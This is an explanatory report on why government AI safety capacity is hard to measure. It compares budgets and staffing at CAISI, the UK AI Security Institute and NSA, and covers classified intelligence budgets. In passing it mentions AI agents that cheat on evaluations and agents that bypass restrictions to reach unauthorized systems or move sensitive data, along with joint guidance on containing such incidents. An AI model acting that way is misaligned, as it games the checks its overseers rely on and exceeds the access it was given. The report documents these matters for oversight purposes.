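# Measuring government AI safety capacity when defense and intelligence budgets are classified

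## What counts as government AI safety capacity, and why is it hard to compare?

Government AI safety capacity is a government's ability to test advanced AI systems, understand their risks and act on the findings. Some of the public bodies that do this work are part of civilian science and technology departments, which publish budgets, and others are part of defense and intelligence agencies, which mostly do not.

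The United States has both kinds, and their tasks overlap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for dangerous abilities, including breaking into computers. It gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes a government loan. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has its own AI security center, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems and develops methods for evaluating them. NSA publishes no budget or staff count for the center, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a tenth of CAISI's size or ten times as large. Any total for US spending on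 AI safety based on public documents therefore leaves out an unknown amount.

### Three bodies and their names

In 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, around the time of a presidential order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, helps write security guidelines,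 assesses foreign models, and leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes its work as testing leading systems before and after release, informing policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researching ways to reduce the risks it finds.

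General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, on September 28, 2023. An NSA study had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Nakasone said the center would be the agency's focal point for applying foreign intelligence to the problem and for contributing to best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. It would work on the secure use of AI in national security systems and in the companies that supply the military.

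Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, reported for the Defense Department's news service that the new center would consolidate AI security work NSA was already doing. Anyone tracking capacity through announcements would record a jump in September 2023, though much of the change may have been a regrouping of existing staff. The center's boundaries are also hard to define. NSA placed it within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, its channel to private industry, but in September 2026 the agency began reorganizing into five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, found it unclear what would become of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

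### Inputs, outputs and demonstrated performance

Capacity has three layers. Inputs are the resources a government commits: money, staff, computing power, access to models, and the authority to make demands or decisions. Outputs are the products of the work, chiefly completed tests and published guidance. Demonstrated performance is evidence that the work succeeds, for instance that testers found a dangerous ability before a model's release, or that a developer fixed a flaw a government team had reported. Inputs are the easiest layer to count but the least direct evidence of whether the work succeeds.

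Money is only one input to capacity, and a poor measure of the others. UK AISI has £66 million a year, but it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing and can examine leading models before their release. A budget table also wouldn't show that its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

Two cost estimates for a stronger CAISI show how much the price depends on what a government already owns. IFP estimated the staff, computing and program costs of the center's assignments at $26 million a year for a "limited" version, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious body with dedicated high-security computing facilities, which would cost $67 million to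 $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. An intelligence agency that already has secure computers and staff with security clearances could probably run the same tests for much less extra money, so equal spending at NSA and CAISI may not buy the same amount of testing.

Authority can shift while budgets stay the same. This happened in 2026, and the appropriation alone would not have revealed any of the changes. In June the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It let the NSA director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" and gave NIST a consultative role. ABC News reported that the administration hired a CAISI director in April and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and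 that officials recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Meanwhile, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give the center a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Outputs have a different weakness: officials choose what to release. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced ("frontier") models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are right, a fall in published evaluations reflects that instruction and does not show how much testing continues. Yet in the autumn of 2026 NIST was still listing new CAISI guidance, including a draft on how to measure the extra help that AI gives a person attempting a task. Counts of evaluations and guidance documents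 would therefore suggest opposite trends at CAISI over the same months.

Evidence of performance is the scarcest kind. A count of completed tests doesn't distinguish good tests from bad ones, and NIST's own publications give reason to worry about test quality. One argues that evaluations of language models gain statistical validity when evaluators specify the statistical model they use to analyze the results, and CAISI has written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Outsiders have even less evidence about classified tests. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, complained that NSA makes its decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Koopman was worried about fairness to developers, but the same secrecy also prevents outsiders from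 judging whether the benchmark works.

### Safety and security

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. It overlaps with AI safety but is narrower, so the choice of term changes which people and budgets to count.

NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines security as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", a phrase Nakasone used in 2023 with "AI" in place of "SI". On its own, the phrase could cover both a model corrupted by an attacker and one trained badly by its developer. NSA's next sentence narrows it to practices that protect training data, models and their abilities from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". The center's stated purpose is to defend AI systems against adversaries.

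UK AISI lists testing models' hacking abilities as a research area, CAISI does this testing in unclassified form, and the June 2026 order put a classified version under NSA's direction. The testing counts as safety work because the ability is dangerous, and as security work because criminals or foreign states could misuse it. But it fits NSA's own definition badly, because a model that is good at attacking other computers is not itself under attack. The order also assigns the decision to NSA's director without mentioning the NSA center, so the people who run the classified tests may work elsewhere in the agency. Both the size of the center and the number of NSA staff who test models are unknown, and learning one would not reveal the other.

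UK AISI's research areas include alignment, which studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, and the control of systems that are "somewhat misaligned". Neither CAISI nor the NSA center includes alignment in its stated tasks. Under a broad definition of safety, alignment research adds to the British total but adds nothing visible to the American one. A strict security definition excludes it from the British total but still counts all of the NSA center's work. Britain can therefore look stronger or weaker relative to the United States depending on the definition, even if staffing doesn't change.

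The line is also shifting. In October 2026 the NSA center, CAISI and other agencies jointly issued guidance on what NSA (2026) calls control incidents, in which AI agents take significant real-world actions that the user did not intend. Examples include agents that bypass restrictions to reach unauthorized systems and agents that move sensitive data where it should not go. Safety researchers have long worried about this behavior, which can occur without an outside attacker. The guidance covers preparing for, containing and reporting such incidents, which is different from researching why models behave this way. A safety count should therefore include only part of the NSA center.

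### Request, appropriation, obligation

Even an unclassified budget contains several figures for the same year, and they can differ widely. A request is what the executive asks for, an appropriation is what the legislature grants, and an obligation is what an agency legally commits to spend, for example by signing a contract. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the fiscal year that began in October 2025, $492 million more than the president had requested.

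A budget figure can be a minimum or a maximum, depending on how Congress words it. Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, but "up to $10,000,000" to CAISI. The best-known figure for CAISI's budget is therefore the most that Congress told NIST to spend through the center that year, and NIST may have committed less.

A yearly budget figure also depends on how multi-year money is divided. The $15 million figure includes part of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool that finances agencies' technology projects. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) reported $10 million for what was then the US AI Safety Institute. IFP splits that sum between fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and adding half of it to the $10 million appropriation makes $15 million for 2026. The Associated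 Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget; with $15 million, the fraction would be nearly one-fifth. Some of the money available in the fund is also uncommitted. On October 1, 2025, it held $292.8 million that it had not yet obligated, according to OpenOMB's *Technology Modernization Fund*.

### Secret, mixed and uncompiled numbers

Officials classify information when they judge that its release could damage national security. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may see it. Classification applies to particular facts, so an agency can publicize a unit's existence, mission and guidance, as NSA does, while keeping its budget and staffing secret. Governments also withhold information without classifying it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White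 House finalized its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 and had not released it a month later. The June order called for a classified benchmarking process but did not require the framework itself to be classified.

A number can be missing from public view for three quite different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

A secret number is one that the government has on file but does not release, such as the NSA's total budget. The government publishes the size of the overall intelligence budget, which includes the NSA's, but not the size of its parts. The published total sets an upper limit on the NSA's budget, but only a disclosure or a leak would reveal the exact figure.

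A mixed number is public but covers more than safety work. The $55 million floor for NIST is a small example. NIST's AI work ranges from assessing Chinese models to building a model that finds safe evacuation routes in a fire, and the figure does not show how much goes to safety. Defense departments' AI totals pose the same problem on a far larger scale. Here again, the published total is a ceiling, and analysts have to estimate what share of it to count as safety spending.

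An uncompiled number is one that nobody, inside or outside government, has worked out. One example is the number of federal employees who spend part of their time on AI safety. CAISI coordinates evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies, but an engineer at one of them who spends a third of the week on such work would not normally appear under AI safety in any budget. Neither declassification nor a freedom-of-information request would produce the number, since no record of it exists and US agencies need only hand over records they hold, not create new ones. Someone would have to define the work and then survey the people who do it.

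The NSA center's budget is secret, and the center may not have its own budget line, because NSA assembled it from existing activities and housed it inside a larger unit. The agency may instead pay for the work out of several lines that also fund other things. In that case, even publishing NSA's full budget would not produce a figure for the center.

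## What do civilian AI institutes publish about their money and staff?

Britain's AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million per financial year and "100+ technical staff", but gives no number for its policy, operations and strategy teams. CAISI's budget is also public, though a staff count is harder to find. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists the posts in NIST's AI work as a whole and the posts that a larger CAISI would add, but not the center's current staff total.

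| Body | Period | Money | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Each financial year; page later than September 2025 | £66 million | Over 100 technical; others — | AI Security Institute, own website |
| CAISI, appropriation | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | — | Federal Budget IQ, quoting Congress |
| CAISI, with loan | Fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | — | IFP, think tank estimate |
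| CAISI, request | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 34 new posts; existing posts — | NIST, budget request |
| All NIST AI work, including CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $56 million | 93 posts | NIST, budget request |
| EU AI Office; Canadian, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes | — | Not checked | Not checked | — |

A dash marks a blank. The five bodies marked "Not checked" in the last row may publish figures, so that row is not evidence of secrecy. The British page is undated, but it names Adam Beaumont as interim director. He took the post in September 2025, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, so the page probably dates from that month or later.

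### CAISI's budget, piece by piece

President Trump signed the act funding NIST for fiscal 2026 on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), so the agency did not know its budget until nearly four months into the year. That year's agreement provided "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the same sum that the center had received in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST uses a slightly higher starting point, $11 million, in its request for 2027.

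IFP gets "about $15 million" by assuming that the $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan arrived evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026. NIST's accounts suggest that it arrived less evenly. They list a $4.3 million transfer "for IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the fund, and no such transfer in the column for 2026. NIST doesn't name the fund, but if this was the first installment of the loan, at most $5.7 million remained for 2026. CAISI would then have had between $10 million and $15.7 million that year.

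Sources also disagree about whether NIST has to pay the money back. IFP calls it a loan. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it a "one-time grant" when she spoke to FedScoop in 2024, and complained that Congress had turned down her request for another $10 million in regular funding. Either way, the money has run out. A $15 million baseline overstates what CAISI can count on after September 2026 by 50%, and by more if repayments come out of later budgets.

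None of these figures shows what CAISI actually spent. NIST received $51 million for all its AI work in fiscal 2025 and committed $38.2 million of it. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, more than its $56 million appropriation, because unspent money had carried over. NIST does not publish the same breakdown for CAISI, which could easily have spent less than its $10 million if it was recruiting slowly or losing people.

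For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for CAISI, made up of the $11 million base plus $16 million for faster testing of new models and for research and published evaluations. This was the only program increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, put the request at $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, suggests a likely reason. NIST's whole AI line would rise by $17 million, of which $16.053 million is for expanding CAISI and $0.947 million is a cost adjustment for the line. Adding the full $17 million to CAISI's base gives $28 million. This small discrepancy arose within one agency in about two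 months, over an entirely unclassified budget.

Congress has enacted neither figure. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) left committee on May 15. According to Gates and Szakal, the House version would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, down from $843.9 million in 2026, so any increase for CAISI would have to come out of a smaller total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on November 12. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally funds agencies at the previous year's rate, is in effect until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. As of early December 2026, CAISI's working figure is therefore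 still the old $10 million, which the Associated Press also reported in November.

Larger figures come from proposed authorizations. An authorization is a law that permits a program and suggests a funding level, but it provides no money until an appropriation follows. The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. That amount reflects a procedural limit more than an estimate of need. According to Transformer, a House rule keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. Roll Call quotes him as conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He told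 a hearing in July that the true need was probably close to $100 million. A separate draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million, but they had not introduced it when Transformer reported on it.

### How many people $15 million can pay for

IFP's cost model can be used to convert a budget into a rough number of staff. The think tank collected the tasks that the administration had given CAISI, mainly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and sorted them into four groups. It estimated the staff each group would need after talking to people at leading evaluation organizations and comparing its numbers with UK AISI's. It put the cost of the "limited" CAISI at $26 million a year and that of an "equipped" one, able to carry out every task, at $84 million.

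The larger version assigns $52 million to specific tasks. Nearly half of that, $24.6 million, is for developing evaluations and standards. Another $13.7 million is for running evaluations and following the progress of AI, $10.2 million is for work with industry and foreign standards bodies, and $3.5 million is for bringing outside experts into government. Leadership, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing account for the rest of the larger version's cost. IFP also expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to share the work of building tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so some of the cost of an "equipped" CAISI would come out of other departments' budgets.

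For each employee, IFP takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, a ratio drawn from NIST's own accounts, and arrives at about $350,000. Overhead adds 10%, which makes $385,000. Outside contracts and grants then add 10% of that sum, and computing adds 8%:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000 per employee

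At that cost per person, $15 million would pay for 33 people. The $10 million appropriation alone would pay for 22, the $27 million request for 59, and an "equipped" CAISI would have about 185. These are estimates of how many people the money could support, not counts of actual staff.

IFP's model applies one salary to everybody, which IFP says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The extra 10% for overhead may also double-count some costs already included in the 1.8 multiplier. Without the extra 10%, $15 million would pay for 36 people.

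NIST's request provides an independent check on IFP's model because it gives the cost of a specific list of jobs. The $16.053 million increase would create 34 posts, or $472,000 per post, and IFP's model would have predicted 35. IFP's total looks about right, but its split between pay and other spending does not match NIST's plans. NIST planned to pay an average salary of $146,000, a quarter less than IFP assumed, and to spend much more on research contracts, equipment and services.

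The list is also a rare official record of whom such a center wants to hire. It includes five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two "senior cyber offense" specialists, as well as engineers, data scientists and a few administrators. NIST may struggle to fill the posts. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that people able to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector.

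NIST expected its 34 posts to supply only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because recruitment would take time. (One full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year, or two people who each start halfway through.) The increase therefore costs $642,000 per full-time equivalent, and $15 million would pay for 23. NIST's AI work as a whole costs about $600,000 per post ($56 million for 93 posts), so $15 million would support 25 posts.

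A reasonable range for a $15 million CAISI is therefore 23 to 36 people, with IFP's 33 toward the top. If only the $10 million appropriation was available, 15 to 24 is more likely. The 93 posts across all of NIST's AI work are a loose upper limit on CAISI's permanent staff. Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had "more than three times" CAISI's staff. If that counted only UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff, it would fit a CAISI staff of about 30, but Transformer gives neither number, and UK AISI's total staff must be larger.

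### Why the British figure per head is so much higher

Dividing £66 million by 100 gives £660,000 per technical employee. The true figure is lower because "100+" is a minimum. At an illustrative round exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £660,000 is $858,000, nearly twice IFP's cost figure for a CAISI employee. This comparison does not establish that British testers are twice as expensive.

Some of the money goes to people outside the institute. UK AISI says it can mobilize more than £15 million in research grants, but doesn't say over how many years. If all £15 million fell in one year, £51 million would be left, or £510,000 per technical employee. Including the policy, operations and strategy teams lowers the average further. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and says this is in line with UK AISI. That would mean 10 to 17 more people and an average of about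 £450,000 ($585,000), which still leaves a gap with IFP's figure. If those teams had 50 people, the average would be £340,000 ($442,000) and the gap would close. The institute publishes nothing that shows which estimate is closer.

Computing may explain part of any remaining gap. Under IFP's formula, a CAISI with a $15 million budget would have about $1 million a year for computing. UK AISI does not publish how much of its budget it spends on computing. It also has priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion, and most or all of their cost falls outside its £66 million budget. For example, a 1% share of those machines would be worth about £15 million, nearly a quarter of the institute's annual budget. The budget therefore understates the institute's resources, but it also overstates its in-house work because it includes grants.

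The choice of exchange rate affects budget comparisons even before they are adjusted for staff numbers. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a pound worth $1.21. Transformer described the British budget as "almost six times" CAISI's $15 million, which implies a pound worth a little under $1.36. Both outlets were rounding, and neither was wrong in substance. But the British budget of £66 million is $79 million at $1.20 to the pound and $89 million at $1.35, a difference as large as CAISI's annual appropriation. Market rates are also a poor guide to what a salary buys, because engineers' pay in London and Washington does not move with the currency.

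### Spending as a share of government

Comparing shares of government budgets avoids exchange rates. IFP says that if the United States spent the same fraction of its total government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on UK AISI, it would spend $850 million a year. The calculation divides £66 million by the British total and multiplies the result by the American total, so the pounds cancel. The result depends on both totals, which IFP's report does not state.

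The choice of spending total matters a great deal because Britain and the United States divide their spending differently. Britain's total for public spending includes local councils and the health service, while US federal spending excludes most of what states and cities spend. Each country also has a narrower total, which covers departments' day-to-day budgets in Britain and the money Congress appropriates each year in the United States. The results below use round totals for the mid-2020s.

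| British total | US total | Equivalent US spending |
|---|---|---|
| All public spending, £1.3 trillion | All federal spending, $7 trillion | $355 million |
| All public spending, £1.3 trillion | Federal, state and local spending, $11 trillion | $560 million |
| Departments' day-to-day budgets, £0.5 trillion | Annual federal appropriations, $1.8 trillion | $240 million |
| Departments' day-to-day budgets, £0.5 trillion | All federal spending, $7 trillion | $920 million |

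Only the last row comes close to IFP's $850 million, and it is the least fair comparison of the four because it excludes state pensions and debt interest from the British total but includes their equivalents in the American one. Getting exactly $850 million from $7 trillion of federal spending would require a British total of about £540 billion, well under half of what the British public sector spends. IFP may have used a different pair of totals, but the ordinary meaning of "total government budget" gives $355 million or $560 million.

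The second and third rows give the closest comparisons, though they are still imperfect. For example, British departmental budgets include the health service, while Medicare, the American health program for older people, lies mostly outside annual appropriations. These two rows suggest that matching Britain's effort would cost the United States $240 million to $560 million a year. A weaker version of IFP's point still holds, since by any of these measures Britain devotes a far larger share of public money to its institute, at least 16 times the American share even if CAISI's budget is $15 million.

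Share of spending is a fair measure of how much priority a government gives the work, but a less clear measure of how much testing it can do. Both institutes examine roughly the same leading systems, and the cost of testing them well depends on the systems, so a government five times as large does not need five times as many people to test the same model. Absolute resources are the better guide to testing capacity, and IFP's $84 million is very close to the £66 million Britain already spends.

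### Borrowed staff and multi-year totals

Shared staff complicate the figures much as shared computers do. A secondee works for one organization while employed by another, and the two may count the same person differently. IFP suggests that CAISI could grow by borrowing people from universities and nonprofits, or by taking federal employees on "non-reimbursable" details, in which the home agency keeps paying the salary. An engineer lent by an intelligence agency on those terms would add to CAISI's capacity without appearing in its budget, and the salary would come from a classified payroll.

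People can also move the other way. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three are about a tenth of CAISI's staff of 33 and probably have more than a tenth of its experience. Kratsios's office also had an estimated 33 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2026, according to the House Science Committee. If CAISI and the White House both counted the three, the government would appear to have gained staff, and if neither did, it would appear to have lost them, even though the same people would be doing much the same work.

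Totals that cover several years are easier to correct, provided the period is known. At $20 million a year, the level in Obernolte's bill, a six-year program would total $120 million. That total is larger than Britain's annual £66 million, but the yearly amount is less than a quarter of it. UK AISI publishes an annual figure for its main budget but none for its "long-term resourcing commitments." Annual budgets also cover different periods, since the British financial year begins in April and the American one in October. That half-year difference is enough to change the ratio between budgets when funding can double or lapse within months.

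CAISI's figures could also become harder to find. The House bill calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered placing it in the Energy, State or Defense department (the administration calls the last the War Department). Energy and Defense have classified facilities and cleared staff, which might make the center more capable on the same budget. But a $10 million or $20 million line that is easy to find in NIST's budget would be much easier to miss in a military one.

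## How much of the intelligence budget can anyone outside see?

A $10 million program is hard to find in an ordinary military budget. It is even harder to find in the US intelligence budget, because the government publishes one total for national programs, one for military programs and very little below either. The two requests for fiscal 2027 add up to $131.9 billion, about 8,800 times CAISI's budget, counted at $15 million. A center of that size at NSA could open, double or close without visibly changing the published figures.

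### The two published totals

The National Intelligence Program (NIP) funds intelligence that serves several departments or the government as a whole. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the 18 US intelligence organizations, manages the program. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP), managed by an under secretary of defense, funds intelligence that supports military operations. Budget specialists call the single published figure for each program its topline.

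The law requires the government to disclose only the total budget of the National Intelligence Program (NIP). The president must disclose the total requested when submitting the annual budget to Congress, and the director of national intelligence must disclose the total appropriated within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. The director need not reveal anything further, such as a particular agency's share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Congress passed the rule on appropriations in 2007 and the rule on requests in its intelligence act for fiscal 2010, according to *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, published by the director's office (ODNI). The president may waive or postpone a disclosure by telling Congress that it would damage national security.

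No law requires the Pentagon to publish the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) topline, but it has released totals for every year since 2007. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* says that releasing the topline "does not jeopardize any classified activities" and that all other MIP figures would stay secret.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 appropriation | 2026 request | 2026 appropriation | 2027 request |
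|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIP | 73.3 | 81.9 | — | 81.9 |
| MIP | 27.8 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 50.0 |
| Both | 101.1 | 115.5 | — | 131.9 |

The NIP request for 2027 comes from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The 2025 appropriation, in ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), includes supplemental funding, which Congress grants outside the regular budget. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) relayed the Pentagon's MIP figure on October 30, 2026. ODNI's matching NIP figure was due the same day, but ODNI's budget table does not list it, so the latest NIP appropriation there is $73.3 billion.

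The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) request rose by $16.4 billion, or 49%, from 2026 to 2027. Congress gave the program $2.7 billion less than requested for 2026, so the 2027 request is 62% above what it received that year. The department published no breakdown of the increase, which is more than a thousand times CAISI's budget, and its only public explanation is that the request matches the secretary's "strategic priorities".

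### A small program inside a large total

$15 million is 0.02% of the NIP's $73.3 billion. ODNI also rounds the topline to the nearest $100 million, so the actual amount could be anywhere between $73.25 billion and $73.35 billion. Three centers with CAISI's budget would fit within the possible rounding error of $50 million in either direction. The full $100 million range is larger than UK AISI's entire budget, or the $84 million IFP estimates for an "equipped" CAISI.

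If NSA opened a $15 million center and nothing else in the NIP changed, the published topline would have an 85% chance of staying the same and a 15% chance of rising by $100 million, nearly seven times the center's cost. This assumes that the true total is equally likely to lie anywhere in its $100 million range.

A more precise NIP total would not solve the problem, because everything else in the NIP changes too. NSA announced its center in the last days of fiscal 2023. The NIP grew by $4.8 billion in fiscal 2024 and shrank by $3.2 billion in fiscal 2025, and neither change is evidence about the center. The gap between request and appropriation also varies widely. Congress gave the NIP $4.6 billion more than the president requested for 2023 and $4.1 billion more for 2024, then $100 million less for 2025. In 2013, automatic spending cuts removed $3.7 billion that Congress had already appropriated.

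A flat topline is equally uninformative. The NIP request was $81.9 billion for both 2026 and 2027, yet NSA's duties grew when the June 2026 order put it in charge of classified tests. The agency could pay for the tests by cutting something else, drawing on another budget or asking for more money later. Growth in the topline also doesn't limit growth in AI safety work, because an agency can expand one program by more than its whole budget grew if it shrinks others.

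The topline is a valid ceiling on AI safety spending, but it is too high to be useful. Judging by the 2025 totals alone, US intelligence agencies could have spent anything from nothing to $101.1 billion of their NIP and MIP money on AI safety. The upper end is about 6,700 times CAISI's budget.

### How one NSA project can draw on several budgets

According to the Congressional Research Service, an activity falls mainly under the National Intelligence Program (NIP) if it supports more than one department or provides a shared service, and mainly under the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) if it meets a need specific to the Defense Department. The NIP covers all of the CIA but only the strategic part of the NSA. MIP money can also extend NIP systems, and some programs have received money from both.

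The classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities could easily draw on more than one of these budgets. Senator Budd's office noted in a letter to the White House that the June order assigns the tests to three officials: the Treasury secretary, the director of NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. NSA's part serves several departments, so by the usual rule it would be mainly NIP spending. If NSA then used the same computers to check a model for a military command, the MIP might pay for that work, or for the extra machines it needed. Treasury and CISA could pay their own staff from their ordinary budgets. ODNI warns that its totals leave out some intelligence-related work that departments do for their own purposes.

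Part of NSA's defensive work has also appeared in unclassified budgets. Tables in past defense authorization acts have listed, under NSA's code, research money for managing encryption keys and for an "Information Systems Security Program". Those lines predate the AI center and their titles do not mention AI, but they could still fund it, since the center belongs to the defensive side of the agency. If they do, some of the center's money is already public but hard to recognize, and it falls outside both intelligence totals. ODNI's announcements exempt "unclassified appropriations" from secrecy but do not list them.

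If an analyst learned that the NIP contained, say, $8 million for the NSA center, that figure would be only a minimum for the center's total funding. Calculating the total would also require the MIP budget, the unclassified defense lines and some rule for dividing the cost of shared computers and staff. Without that rule, two honest accountants could reach quite different totals.

### The 2013 leak and the redacted budget books

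Each year ODNI's chief financial officer sends the intelligence committees classified "justification books" that explain every program in the NIP, and the Pentagon prepares similar books for the MIP. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long campaigned for disclosure, keeps a public archive called *Intelligence Budget Data*. It lists redacted books from ODNI, from the agencies that run spy satellites and analyze their images, and from the MIP. None are from NSA, and the most recent cover fiscal 2016, seven years before NSA announced its AI center.

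The best view of NSA's budget came from a leak. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, took a top-secret summary of the 2013 NIP request, and Barton Gellman and Greg Miller of the Washington Post reported on it in August of that year. The request totaled $52.6 billion, matching ODNI's figure, and included about $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for NSA. The Post withheld much of the detail, but outsiders could compare the main agencies using the government's own current numbers for the first time since the Cold War.

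NSA received a little over 20% of the National Intelligence Program (NIP) budget in 2013. If its share is the same today, it would get about $15 billion of the $73.3 billion appropriated for 2025. This estimate is rough because technology spending can change a lot in 12 years, and it leaves out NSA's money from the Military Intelligence Program (MIP). It lowers the ceiling from $101 billion to perhaps $15 billion, which is very useful for studying intelligence agencies but hardly helps with AI safety, because a center with CAISI's budget would be only a thousandth of NSA's share.

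A similar leak today would help only if it broke spending down several levels further. A table of spending by agency, or even by NSA's main programs, would probably include the NSA center's funding in a larger item for cybersecurity or research.

### The $9 billion chip request

In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report, citing current and former officials, that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced computer chips for the spy agencies. The reported plan also involved $800 million in reprogrammed money, which Congress had originally granted for other purposes.

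The $9 billion for chips is impossible to locate in the published totals, even though it is 600 times CAISI's budget and equal to 11% of the NIP request. The NIP request for 2027 came out a month before the story and showed no growth, so the chips either displaced other spending or were not in it. They could easily fit within the MIP request's $16.4 billion increase, or within an emergency request that the White House sent to Congress in June, mostly to cover the war with Iran. DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026) reports that the emergency request includes $12.1 billion for "other classified programs", with no further description. No public evidence ties the chips to any of these requests, and Congress could still grant less than the White House approved.

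The $800 million is even harder to trace because reprogramming moves money within a budget after Congress has passed it. If all $800 million, more than 50 times CAISI's budget, stayed within the NIP, its purpose could change without affecting the topline.

Very little of this money may go to safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials worried that a chip shortage was making the agencies fall behind in "testing and deploying" AI tools for espionage. Testing here may only mean checking whether a model translates intercepted messages well enough to use. Measuring how much a model could help an attacker break into a power company is a different task, though the same chips can be used for both. Defense One (2026) described NSA as one of the agencies bringing AI into everyday intelligence work and also as one of those building the classified tests. It is similarly unclear whether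 NSA's classified contract with the AI developer Anthropic covers intelligence work, safety testing, or both.

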